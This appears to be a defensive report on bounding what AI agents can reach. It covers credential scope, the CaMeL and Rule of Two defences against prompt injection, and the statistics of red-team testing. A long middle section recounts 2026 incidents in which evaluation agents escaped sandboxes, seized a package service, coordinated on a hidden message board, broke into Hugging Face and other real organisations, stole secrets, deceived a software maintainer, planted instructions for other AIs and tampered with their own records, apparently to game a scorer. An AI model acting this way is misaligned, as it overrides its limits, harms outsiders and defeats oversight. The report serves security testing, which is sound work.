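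| Does the agent use what it finds? | Plant canary credentials and run the agent | It uses a canary or a stray real key |

Companies can easily get the server check wrong because a tool may hide the delete function from the agent while the token behind the tool still allows deletion. An agent that can read the token and run its own code can then bypass the tool, so a test should count deletion as blocked only if the server refuses it. OpenAI similarly advises companies to ensure that authorisation remains effective when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

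Shared credentials make it hard to tell from the logs who did what, and a company can't revoke one without interrupting everyone who uses it. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI involved a shared credential. Long-lived credentials give an intruder more time, and Charnock and colleagues cite security reports that leaked keys can stay valid for months. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends using a narrowly scoped identity that expires for actions with serious outside effects. Rashidi describes a system called PORTICO that goes further, revoking each permission as soon as the agent finishes the subtask that needed it.

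An agent may ignore the canaries and use a real key that somebody left behind by accident. Testers should therefore also watch for use of the real keys and stop the run if it happens, since the agent may then be acting on a live system. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, sends all model calls through a proxy that enforces the quota and keeps a log, because an agent might use leaked keys to get around its quota. A tester would also need to check that the network rules block direct calls, which the proxy can't limit.

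### The share of rights a task never needs

A simple measure of excess access is the share of granted rights that the task never needs. If G is the set of rights the agent has and N is the subset the task needs, then

U = (|G| − |N|) / |G|.

Suppose the coding agent has to repair a login page and has these 12 rights:

| Source of the rights | Needed for the repair | Not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket tool | Read the assigned ticket | Read other tickets; reply to customers; delete tickets |
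| Repository token | Read the website's code; write a branch | Read other repositories; delete branches |
| Package proxy | Fetch packages the project lists | Fetch any other package |
| Build | Run the tests | Use the deployment token |

The task needs five of the agent's 12 rights, so U, the share it doesn't need, is 7/12, or 58%. Removing either the deployment token or the right to delete tickets lowers U to 6/11, or 55%, although the deployment token is far more dangerous because it can change production. The company should report the most serious unneeded right next to the percentage.

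The percentage also depends on how finely the engineer divides the rights. If the engineer split "read other repositories" into six rights, one for each repository, U would rise from 58% to 71% without any change in the agent's access. Percentages are therefore comparable only when they are based on the same list of rights.

The engineer can log the rights that successful runs use, remove the others, and run the tasks again to find out which rights the tasks need. Some rights will be needed for only one ticket in several hundred, and the agent could request those when it needs them. An agent with a low U can still have a high ceiling. For example, a payment agent may need every right it has and still be able to send money to the wrong person.

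### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, limits how a planted instruction can misuse the agent's remaining rights. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains the design with the example of a user who wants a summary of some meeting notes sent to a colleague. A privileged model sees the request but never the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised, and sends the summary to the colleague. A quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary, but has no tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from and can check a security policy before every tool call.

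An instruction hidden in the notes can spoil the summary or influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new branch or a step that sends another email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity.

The policies matter because an attacker can also do damage within a valid program, for example by changing what the email contains. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with policy checks off, 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but became far less useful. In the reruns, when asked to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the privileged model wrote a program that could call any tool the file's instructions called for, which gave control back to whoever wrote the file.

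Other evaluations from 2026 also found strong protection but fewer completed tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on an adapted version of CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for *SecureClaw*'s own defence. The comparison may understate what CaMeL can do, because SecureClaw is a competing design and CaMeL ran through an adapter. An earlier evaluation by He and colleagues found a loss of only about 20%.

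Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, tested CaMeL on harder attacks. They took 40 cases from AgentDojo in which no attack worked on GPT-5.6 Luna, even without a defence, and rewrote each planted instruction so that it applied only under a certain condition, concerned the same topic as the user's task, and changed the content of an action instead of adding a new one. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded without a defence, and one succeeded against CaMeL. With CaMeL, the agent completed 11 of the 40 user tasks. With PromptArmor, which uses a model to remove suspicious instructions, three attacks succeeded and the agent completed 36 tasks. Chance could easily explain the difference between one and three successful attacks, but not the difference in completed tasks.

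*MetaPermit* (2026) suggests that work was lost because the privileged model must write one complete, valid program. MiniMax-M2.7 often wrote the part that fetched the data but stopped before the part the user wanted. Stronger models should do better, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their own extension of CaMeL caused less lost work as models improved. But Luna had completed all 40 of the original tasks without CaMeL, so a model can be good at the work and still struggle to plan it without seeing the data. This problem is probably worse for a coding agent, which often can't know what to change until it has read the ticket and the code.

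CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each using CaMeL: one queried a database of job applicants, one coordinated the work, and one sent notifications. An instruction planted in the database had no effect on the first two agents' programs. But the coordinating agent included the database text in its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. Their extension fixes this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the extension. The demonstrated attack is stronger evidence of the weakness than the small difference between the last two rates.

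In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) plant text that poses as trusted data, for instance by making the agent believe that a project's maintainer wrote a stranger's comment. Against leading defences, these attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time, compared with at most 0.7% for ordinary planted instructions. Choi and colleagues argue that most defences, including those with two models, separate instructions from data but not trusted data from untrusted data. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the two-model design to agents that operate a screen, where it has a related weakness. A fake cookie banner and altered pixels still got past its checks.

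An assume-breach test of CaMeL replaces the quarantined model with a script that returns values an attacker would choose. The tester then sees which tool calls the policies allow with those values. Designs that let less information through are easier to test. In *L3M* (2026), an agent that sorts bug reports leaves all reading of the public page to a separate agent, which has no files or network access and can pass back only "yes", "no" or "unclear". A tester can try all three answers and see the most that a hijacked reader could achieve.

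### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule for designers that doesn't depend on a particular architecture. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change something or communicate externally.

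An agent that needs to process untrusted input, access sensitive data or systems, and change state or communicate externally should not work autonomously. At a minimum, it needs human approval or another reliable check. A coding agent has all three capabilities if it reads tickets from the public, can see company secrets, and can change code. To comply, the company could accept tickets only from trusted staff, remove the secrets, or have a person approve each change. Meta gives the example of an internal coding agent that keeps the second and third capabilities but filters everything it reads by author.

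An agent's configuration may also change during a session. It could start by browsing the internet, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it gains access to internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, so that text the agent read online can't later cause it to send out private data.

There seems to be no published evaluation of the Rule of Two comparable to those of CaMeL, perhaps because it is a design principle that every company would implement differently. Meta warns that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and that the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. The Rule of Two also applies only within a single session, which is a problem for agents with memory. Chang and colleagues note that a malicious rule stored in memory can return later as trusted guidance. An agent could therefore pick up an instruction in a session with [A] and [C] and act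 on it in a later session with [B] and [C].

In an assume-breach test, the tester tries to restore the property the agent is supposed to lack. If the agent should have no access to private data [B], a hostile script searches its environment for some. If it should be unable to change anything or send messages [C], the script tries every tool that might do either. If it should not receive outside text [A], the tester tries to get such text past the filter, including through memory and trusted colleagues' documents. If any of these attempts works, the agent has all three properties, even if it was designed to have only two.

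### How much agents leak without an attacker

A ceiling test also needs a baseline, or the tester may blame an attacker for leaks that would have happened anyway. The earlier of two government exercises provides only part of that baseline. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI institutes from several countries tested two agents on leakage and fraud, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The agents passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks on average.

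The tasks included malicious requests and planted instructions, so these figures don't measure how often agents behave safely in ordinary use. Other tasks were ordinary requests with a hidden risk, such as posting a file of tweets in which one tweet contained a password. An agent also failed an ordinary task if it refused or couldn't operate the tools, and about 30% of ordinary tasks in English failed in execution. Each result came from a single run, and the organisers cared more about testing methods than about the scores.

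The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes then tested agents for data leaks without an attacker. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) covers 12 office, customer-service and personal tasks. In one, the agent had to schedule a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes also mentioned that the user's company might sue the other company, which only internal staff were supposed to see.

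Each institute built its own test environment and ran three unnamed models ten times on every task. A judge model checked each run against separate lists of correctness and safety criteria. Summed across the published results, 189 of the 703 runs that counted (27%) met every criterion. Of the 678 runs in which the judge could assess safety, 287 (42%) failed at least one safety criterion. The rate was 21% for Model B, 51% for Model A and 55% for Model C.

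Agents often mishandled data even when they completed the task correctly. In Singapore's tests of a delivery inquiry, Models A and C met every correctness criterion in every run, but neither met every safety criterion in any run. In a refund task, one agent noted that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk flags, but pasted them into its reply and then reported that it had kept them private.

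An agent can also look safe because it fails before it reaches the sensitive data. Baek and colleagues therefore excluded safety criteria that a run never tested, and reported the share excluded. For Model C on the Korean tasks, that share was 19.1% in Korea's environment and 2.5% in Singapore's. The environment also affected other results, such as Model B's on the Singaporean tasks, where it was fully correct and safe in 58% of Singapore's runs and 35% of Korea's. Because results vary with the environment, a company can't simply adopt these figures as its own baseline.

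The customer in the study's delivery task acted somewhat like an attacker by pushing for confidential supplier details. But no one planted instructions, and many of the failures came from requests from ordinary colleagues. The agents mostly worked with internal data and could send messages, a combination that the Rule of Two permits.

A company can use such a baseline by running the same tasks with and without a planted instruction. Suppose its agent leaks a canary in 20% of ordinary runs and 65% of runs with the instruction. The attack adds 45 percentage points, and even with a perfect defence against injection, the agent would still leak in 20% of runs. The ordinary leaks also show that the agent can reach the data and send it out, so the tester can add that action to the reachable set before any attack begins.

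### What outside evaluators could check

Charnock and colleagues' September 2026 paper also sets out what evaluators with employee-level access should check about the permissions of an AI developer's internal agents. The evaluators would examine whether staff deliberately fit each agent's tools, permissions and credentials to its task, and who approves an increase. They would also test whether an agent can obtain more credentials, data or computing power than it needs. Charnock and colleagues single out computing power because an agent with unauthorised access to it could keep itself running, or expand its activity, without anyone knowing.

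The same evaluators would attack the sandboxes in use and measure how long a successful escape goes unnoticed. They would launch some of these attacks from a supporting service, assuming an agent has already taken it over. They would also ask why some agents have no sandbox. Anthropic reports that only some of its internal agents run in one.

There is some evidence that this kind of access is useful. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The exercise did not cover permissions and credentials as a whole, and a one-off review goes out of date when a company changes its tools. Charnock and colleagues therefore want continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not merely embarrassing findings, and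 serious unresolved problems would go to its board or another oversight body.

Evaluators with this much access are a security risk, so Charnock and colleagues suggest giving them only the permissions that relevant staff have and logging what they do. They also mention contracts that would let a developer withdraw before publication. Such a clause might persuade more companies to take part, but it would also let them suppress the worst findings. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and the value of those commitments will depend heavily on terms like these.

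## Evaluations that reached real systems in 2026

When a boundary fails during a ceiling test, the test can become an attack on people who never agreed to take part. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all disclosed such cases in 2026. OpenAI's case, which led to the intrusion at Hugging Face, is the most serious and best documented. In that case, boundaries failed one after another over about two months, and staff noticed several of the failures at the time.

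### Early signs in May

OpenAI ran its research agents in separate containers, which should have kept them from influencing one another. The isolation failed because one agent could write files where another could read them. Many of the agents installed software through the same package service, OpenAI's own copy of a commercial product called Artifactory, with the same credential. OpenAI has traced the first file an agent wrote there to 20 April, and from 12 May agents used such files to ask one another for help.

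The network boundary failed on 26 May. The rules blocked direct connections from the containers to the internet, but agents used a request-forgery flaw to make the package service contact outside addresses for them. On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload misused a web cache they were allowed to browse through. They found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had exposed publicly, used them to create a repository, and set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's platform. The cache was meant to enforce central rules on internet use, but those rules evidently didn't stop an agent from acting through a stranger's account. OpenAI has no evidence that the second episode contributed to the July intrusion.

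Around this time, an internal team saw some of the message-board activity and forbidden internet access. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

### The compromised package service in June

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package service. An old function in the service's login system failed to reject forged tokens, and the shared credential gave the agents a legitimate login to start from. They created their own accounts and installed plug-ins that let them run code on the service. They kept this control until 4 July, when their heavy use crashed the service.

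OpenAI's monitoring picked this up on 27 June, when a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

After the crash, a second alert led responders to the unauthorised administrator access. OpenAI took the service offline, built a clean copy, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable functions. It reported the flaw to the product's developer on 6 July and resumed its hacking evaluations the next day. Incident response leaders did not yet know how significant the message board was. The repair closed one flaw, but many agents could still reach a shared service with its own internet connection.

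### Internet access on 8 July

The clean copy went online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. OpenAI had restricted the requests that agents could make to the service, and three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed. The agents then found another previously unknown flaw, and by 00:06 on 8 July one of them had used the copy to open a page on the public internet. That afternoon they started a new message board. According to Wijk and colleagues, this required only the minimal permissions an agent needs to install packages, so removing the shared credential had not prevented it.

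Two agents took full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes on 9 July. This was a serious failure of isolation, but a stronger virtual machine would not have kept the agents offline, because the first internet access had come a day earlier.

On the same day, agents broke into an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online without a login. The application gave them a more flexible base than the package service, which could make only limited kinds of request. Modal says its own platform and isolation were not breached.

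### The intrusion of 11 to 13 July

Hugging Face's first barrier was its user accounts, which worked as designed. But on 10 July an agent found 14 credentials that users had left in a public dataset (Wijk and colleagues mention two) and posted them on the message board.

The next barrier was the service that processes uploaded datasets, which should have treated every upload as data. Early on 11 July, an agent used an upload to exploit a file-handling flaw, and the service returned private files, including production credentials. About eleven and a half hours later, agents used a code-injection flaw to run commands on the same service.

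Limits on each server's privileges then failed to contain the damage because the compromised servers held credentials for other parts of the system. Around midnight, an agent used one of these credentials to get administrator-level access to a cluster, a group of machines that run containers together. OpenAI estimates that the agents went from one container to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, using a stolen key to the company's private network to get past the network restrictions that protected some of the code. They also altered one private repository and proposed a change to it, but the change never reached a released product.

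The attack slowed at about 01:30 on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended at once, including those of the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect an outside process killed the runs, but don't know which one. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Detection on 19 July

OpenAI did not recognise the intrusion while it was happening. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

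Agents were meanwhile attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. From 9 July they exploited a cache-poisoning flaw to replace a trusted exercise image in the package service with one of their own, though OpenAI found no sign that any workload ran it. On 13 July they stole the key that the service used to sign administrator tokens. On 19 July a different internal model found this key in storage that anyone on the service could read, and used it to regain administrator access. Blocking the original login flaw did not prevent this, because the agent could sign valid tokens. Agents also escaped from a container that day through a kernel flaw that was already public, so updating the kernel promptly would probably have prevented the escape.

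At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool raised an alert about unusual use of internal accounts. OpenAI began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring, and took over the machine hosting a container. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in, which linked the two cases.

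### The outside review

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour, and they spent six days at the company. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents took part in the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so most never joined the board. About 700 of the agents on the board joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

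A few agents showed some restraint. One judged the attack malicious and refused to join it, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to a dataset. A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one. One agent that considered it reasoned that there was no user to notify.

OpenAI chose the review period, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the reviewers. The review did not cover the earlier training incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure or the quality of the company's safeguards. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but the reviewers say the report omits nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. They also admit that some of their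 decisions about the text were influenced by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outside reviewers.

The volume of material was a bigger problem. The reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Sol was one of the two models under investigation, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. The reviewers found that Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Some agents had also tampered with parts of their own records, though only on a small scale as far as the reviewers could tell.

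The message count is probably reliable because it comes from a direct copy of the board. Figures on what the agents were doing and why depend more on Sol's judgement.

### Solutions or the scorer

OpenAI presents the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding or stealing solutions to the ExploitGym tasks, but the reviewers, Wijk and colleagues, conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. In their sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, Sol classified about 60% as primarily interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Most agents had both motives, since 89 of the 100 showed some interest in solutions or records.

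The strongest evidence for the reviewers' account is that the agents could already calculate the answer to any task. They expected that the scorer might disqualify them for doing so, and a stolen answer would have carried the same risk. In support of OpenAI's account, the files the agents took included private material from CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. But records of other agents' attempts might also have revealed how scoring worked, so the downloads fit both accounts. The reviewers' account seems more likely for the height of the attack.

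The difference matters for prevention. If agents are only looking for solutions, a tester can remove the answers from every place an agent might reach. But an agent trying to understand or deceive the scorer has a reason to attack any system that might hold information about the scorer, even one with no answers.

### Open internet by mistake

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. All six involved exercises by Irregular, a company that runs hacking evaluations for AI developers. The machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and neither had noticed.

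Four of the runs hit the same company because the exercise's fictional target had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.

Another run harmed people who had no connection to the target. An exercise document included instructions for employees to install a software package that did not exist, so Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package under that name in PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The package sent out the security company's credentials, and Claude used them to get further into that company's systems. Early in the run, Claude had reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, but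 it then persuaded itself that everything was simulated. Anthropic thinks the lengths Claude went to fell short of ideal behaviour whatever it believed, and plans more training on this.

In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application with basic techniques. It stopped on its own when it identified the target as real. This model was the newest of the three. Anthropic considers this a possible sign that more advanced models respond better, but acknowledges that three incidents with different tasks are very weak evidence.

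The rate of one in 23,500 covers every run in which internet access was possible, so the rate in runs with this mistake may have been far higher. The first incident was in April, but Anthropic found it only when it went looking in late July. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected the break-ins either.

### Open internet by choice

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* (2026) explains that a capable human attacker would have the internet, so a test of the most that models can do should include it. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

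In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When somebody challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people, and planted instructions where other companies' AI systems might read and follow them. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of a file opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

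Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The actions occurred in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and 1 of 35 Sol runs (3%). This comparison is less reliable because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

A faulty prompt was part of the cause. In several runs, it led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly, so fixing the prompt would not have been enough.

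Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the developers' new tools. But Hugging Face reported the intrusion before OpenAI realised that its agents were involved, and AISI is a government body with no model to sell.

### Why the route matters

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to the internet | Flaws in a permitted service | A connection left open by mistake | A connection opened on purpose |
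| From first outside activity to the stop | 11 days (8 to 19 July) | About three months | Three days |
| Known effect on outsiders | Intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems; use of other people's accounts | Break-ins at three organisations; malicious code on 15 systems | Deceptive contact with real people, but no harm found |

Only OpenAI's agents had to get past a barrier to reach the internet. OpenAI needed further barriers that would hold after the package service failed. Anthropic and Irregular could have prevented their incidents by checking, before each evaluation, whether the machines could contact an outside server. That check would not have helped AISI, which already knew the connection was open and had to decide what to let agents do with it.

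### Testing without harming outsiders

Isolation should be nested, as in SandboxEscapeBench, so that an agent that breaks out of one layer is still inside another. OpenAI also had several layers, but an agent could get around all of them through the package service. The tester should therefore work out in advance where the agent would be after each break, including the takeover of a permitted service, and make sure that it could not reach outsiders from any of those places.

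A simulated internet removes most of the danger of testing an agent that needs websites and packages. It can contain frozen copies of real pages, a package registry that nobody else uses, and scripted people who answer messages. AISI's later test of GPT-6 Astra worked roughly this way, and it revealed a complete supply-chain attack without deceiving a real maintainer. A simulation is less realistic, however, so an agent may notice it and behave differently. A general internet connection would be hard to justify after these incidents, but if a test needs a live website, the tester can open that single address for reading and block logins and uploads.

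Runs should not share services either. Each run can have its own copy of the package service, which the tester destroys afterwards. Cleaning a shared copy is riskier, because material left by earlier agents was enough to restore administrator access on 19 July. Separate copies also remove the message board and most of the help that agents can give one another. If the test is meant to measure cooperation between agents, the tester can put a chosen group of them in one closed environment.

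The instructions should list the systems that are in scope, forbid everything else, and tell the agent to stop if a system might be real. They should also name a way to report a problem, because some of the July agents saw no way to reach a human. Fictional companies need names that no real company uses. Domains that nobody can register, such as those ending in .test, would have prevented the mix-up in the Opus 4.7 runs. Written rules take little effort to write and prevent honest mistakes, but they can't replace a technical limit.

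Someone also has to monitor the run as it happens. AISI discovered its incident because a general security system detected traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. An agent that used an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. The agent should not be able to reach the monitoring system or its credentials, but at OpenAI it could by the afternoon of 19 July.

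OpenAI staff had evidence of the problem in May, June and early July, yet the evaluations continued or soon resumed. Testers should agree beforehand which events end a run, and let the person on call stop it without asking permission. They should also rehearse the stop, since ending thousands of runs may take longer than expected. AISI terminated all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. If OpenAI had done the same on 19 July, the runs would have ended at about 13:00, more than an hour and a half before the agents read the 956 secrets.

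Outsiders affected by a test need to know quickly, because they may have to replace credentials and remove malicious files. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the stolen credentials. Anthropic identified its incidents on 24 July and notified the affected organisations on Monday 27 July, but it had still not reached one of them when it published. Three days is a long time if a company's stolen credentials still work. A first warning needs only the time of the activity and the accounts or systems involved, and the explanation can follow. Testers also have to consider others besides the obvious victim. Anthropic informed the PyPI team, and AISI worked with GitHub, which its agents had misused, to remove what the agents left behind and notify the users they had contacted.

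### Changes since the incidents

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely on 20 July. It also required a small virtual machine for every workload in the affected research environment, cut off outgoing traffic at first, and later removed the package service from that environment. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal model behind most of the intrusion. In its new design, high-risk workloads have two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure. Neither a workload nor a compromised service should be able to change its own network limits.

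OpenAI now also uses software to monitor agents' reasoning and actions in training and evaluation runs, as well as in internal coding work, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the people on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is still building tools to halt one type of evaluation company-wide and to end a run automatically when nobody responds.

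OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate knowing what to look for. The rule about pausing may help more than the better detection, because responders found the message board in June and let the run continue.

Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It has promised broader continuous monitoring of transcripts, better investigation tools and stricter checks on its vendors. These measures address the right weaknesses, but Anthropic gave no response times comparable to OpenAI's in its July announcement, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether it has kept the promise.

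AISI's changes closely match what went wrong. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. AISI is adding detailed network controls to its simulated networks, the only evaluations that lacked them. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a run, and it will check that tasks can be solved by the intended route. AISI and Anthropic are arranging independent reviews by METR, and AISI is searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

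## What a test result proves

The July intrusion proved that OpenAI's agents could break into another company's production servers. A thousand runs of the same evaluation without incident would not have ruled out that ability. One confirmed instance of an action shows that an agent can take it with a given configuration and amount of effort. Runs without an incident only put an upper bound on how often the action is likely to happen under the same conditions, and no number of runs brings that bound to zero.

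To show that an action is out of reach, a company needs an argument about the boundary on the agent's actions, such as a complete map of the reachable actions that excludes it. Such an argument isn't always available, because no algorithm can determine for every system whether an action is reachable.

A single crossing doesn't show how easy the action is. An action is in the reachable set only if its success probability is at least ε, and one success is weak evidence about that probability. If ε is 50%, the tester can repeat the attack from the start, and five successes in five fresh attempts would show with 95% confidence that the probability is above 50%. For an action as serious as wiping the production database, the company should presumably repair the boundary after the first success.

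### The arithmetic of repeated runs

If an action has probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in k runs is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If an agent has a 0.5% chance of taking an action in each independent run, the chance of seeing that action at least once is 39% in 100 runs and 99.3% in 1,000. A team that stops after 100 runs would miss the action more often than not.

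The same formula gives an upper limit on the event rate when every run is clean. If the rate were 1%, 300 runs would all be clean only about 5% of the time, so 300 clean runs put the upper limit at about 1% with 95% confidence. A 1% rate would still mean about 100 events in 10,000 runs. The "rule of three" approximates the limit as 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

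When the event occurs in some runs, the results give an interval for its rate. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of AISI's 122 runs on the live internet, or 8.2%. The 95% interval, calculated with the common Wilson method, is roughly 4.5% to 14.4%. But the runs involved seven models, and nine of the ten affected runs came from one of them, so the interval doesn't describe any particular model.

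### Runs that share a cause

All of these formulas assume that the runs are independent. Suppose one in every 200 of a company's sandbox images contains a flaw, and its agent always finds the flaw and escapes through it. The average escape rate across images is 0.5%. If the company runs 1,000 tests on a single image, its chance of seeing an escape is still 0.5%, rather than the 99.3% it would be if the runs were independent, because every run uses the same image.

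Milder dependence also weakens a clean result. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses a standard correction that divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs in each group of similar runs and ρ is the correlation within a group. If 300 runs consist of 12 scenarios with 25 variants each, and ρ is 0.1, they carry about as much information as 88 independent runs, and the limit rises from about 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur calls the correction a rough heuristic and prefers a statistical model that represents the dependence directly.

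An adaptive attacker's chance of success changes from one attempt to the next, so early attempts may not predict later ones. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert makes a hundred attempts in it. An independent repeat has to start again with a different operator or random seed and share nothing with the first campaign.

Whether a company counts campaigns or individual attempts makes a large difference to what it can claim. Five failed campaigns of 100 attempts each put an upper limit of only about 45% on a campaign's chance of success. Treating them as 500 independent attempts would give a limit of 0.6% per attempt, which looks far better but assumes an independence the attackers were trying to break. Kaur thinks this is the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the calculation in their own favour.

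### The evidential ceiling

Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, uses "evidential ceiling" for the most that any single result could change the odds that a model is unsafe, given a limit on how much testing can be done. This is a property of the test and is separate from the agent's own ceiling, so an agent capable of great harm can be given a test with a low evidential ceiling.

The derivation compares two hypotheses about a model. Under the first, its harm rate is p, which is unacceptable. Under the second, the rate is half of that, which is acceptable. A clean result on n independent prompts is less likely if the higher rate is true, by the ratio

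Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

The new odds of the higher rate are the prior odds multiplied by Λ. With p = 0.1% and 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, Λ is 0.77, so a clean result reduces the odds by only 23%. Reducing them by a factor of F requires about 2 ln(F)/p clean prompts, so a harm that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many.

| Harm rate | Clean prompts that halve the odds | Clean prompts that cut the odds tenfold | Chance of 520 clean prompts despite this rate |
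|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 59.4% |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 94.9% |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 99.5% |

A clean result is therefore strong evidence against common harms and very weak evidence against rare ones. If a tester can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds of a harm rate below about 0.0014%. For harms that may be this rare, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

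Kaur also argues that a clean result can outweigh an observed failure. With 520 prompts and a 1% rate of harmful outputs, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence, in bits, as a single harmful output. A 1% rate would produce about five harmful outputs, so seeing only one is also evidence for a lower rate, as Kaur acknowledges. This comparison only concerns how often harm occurs. If a canary fires once in 520 runs, the boundary has failed, even though the rate may well be low.

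In Kaur's calculation, a reproduced finding is much stronger evidence than a clean result about whether a model can produce a harm at all. If the checking procedure has a false-positive rate of 1%, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 100. A clean result barely changes those odds, however many prompts the test includes, because even a capable model would rarely produce the harm.

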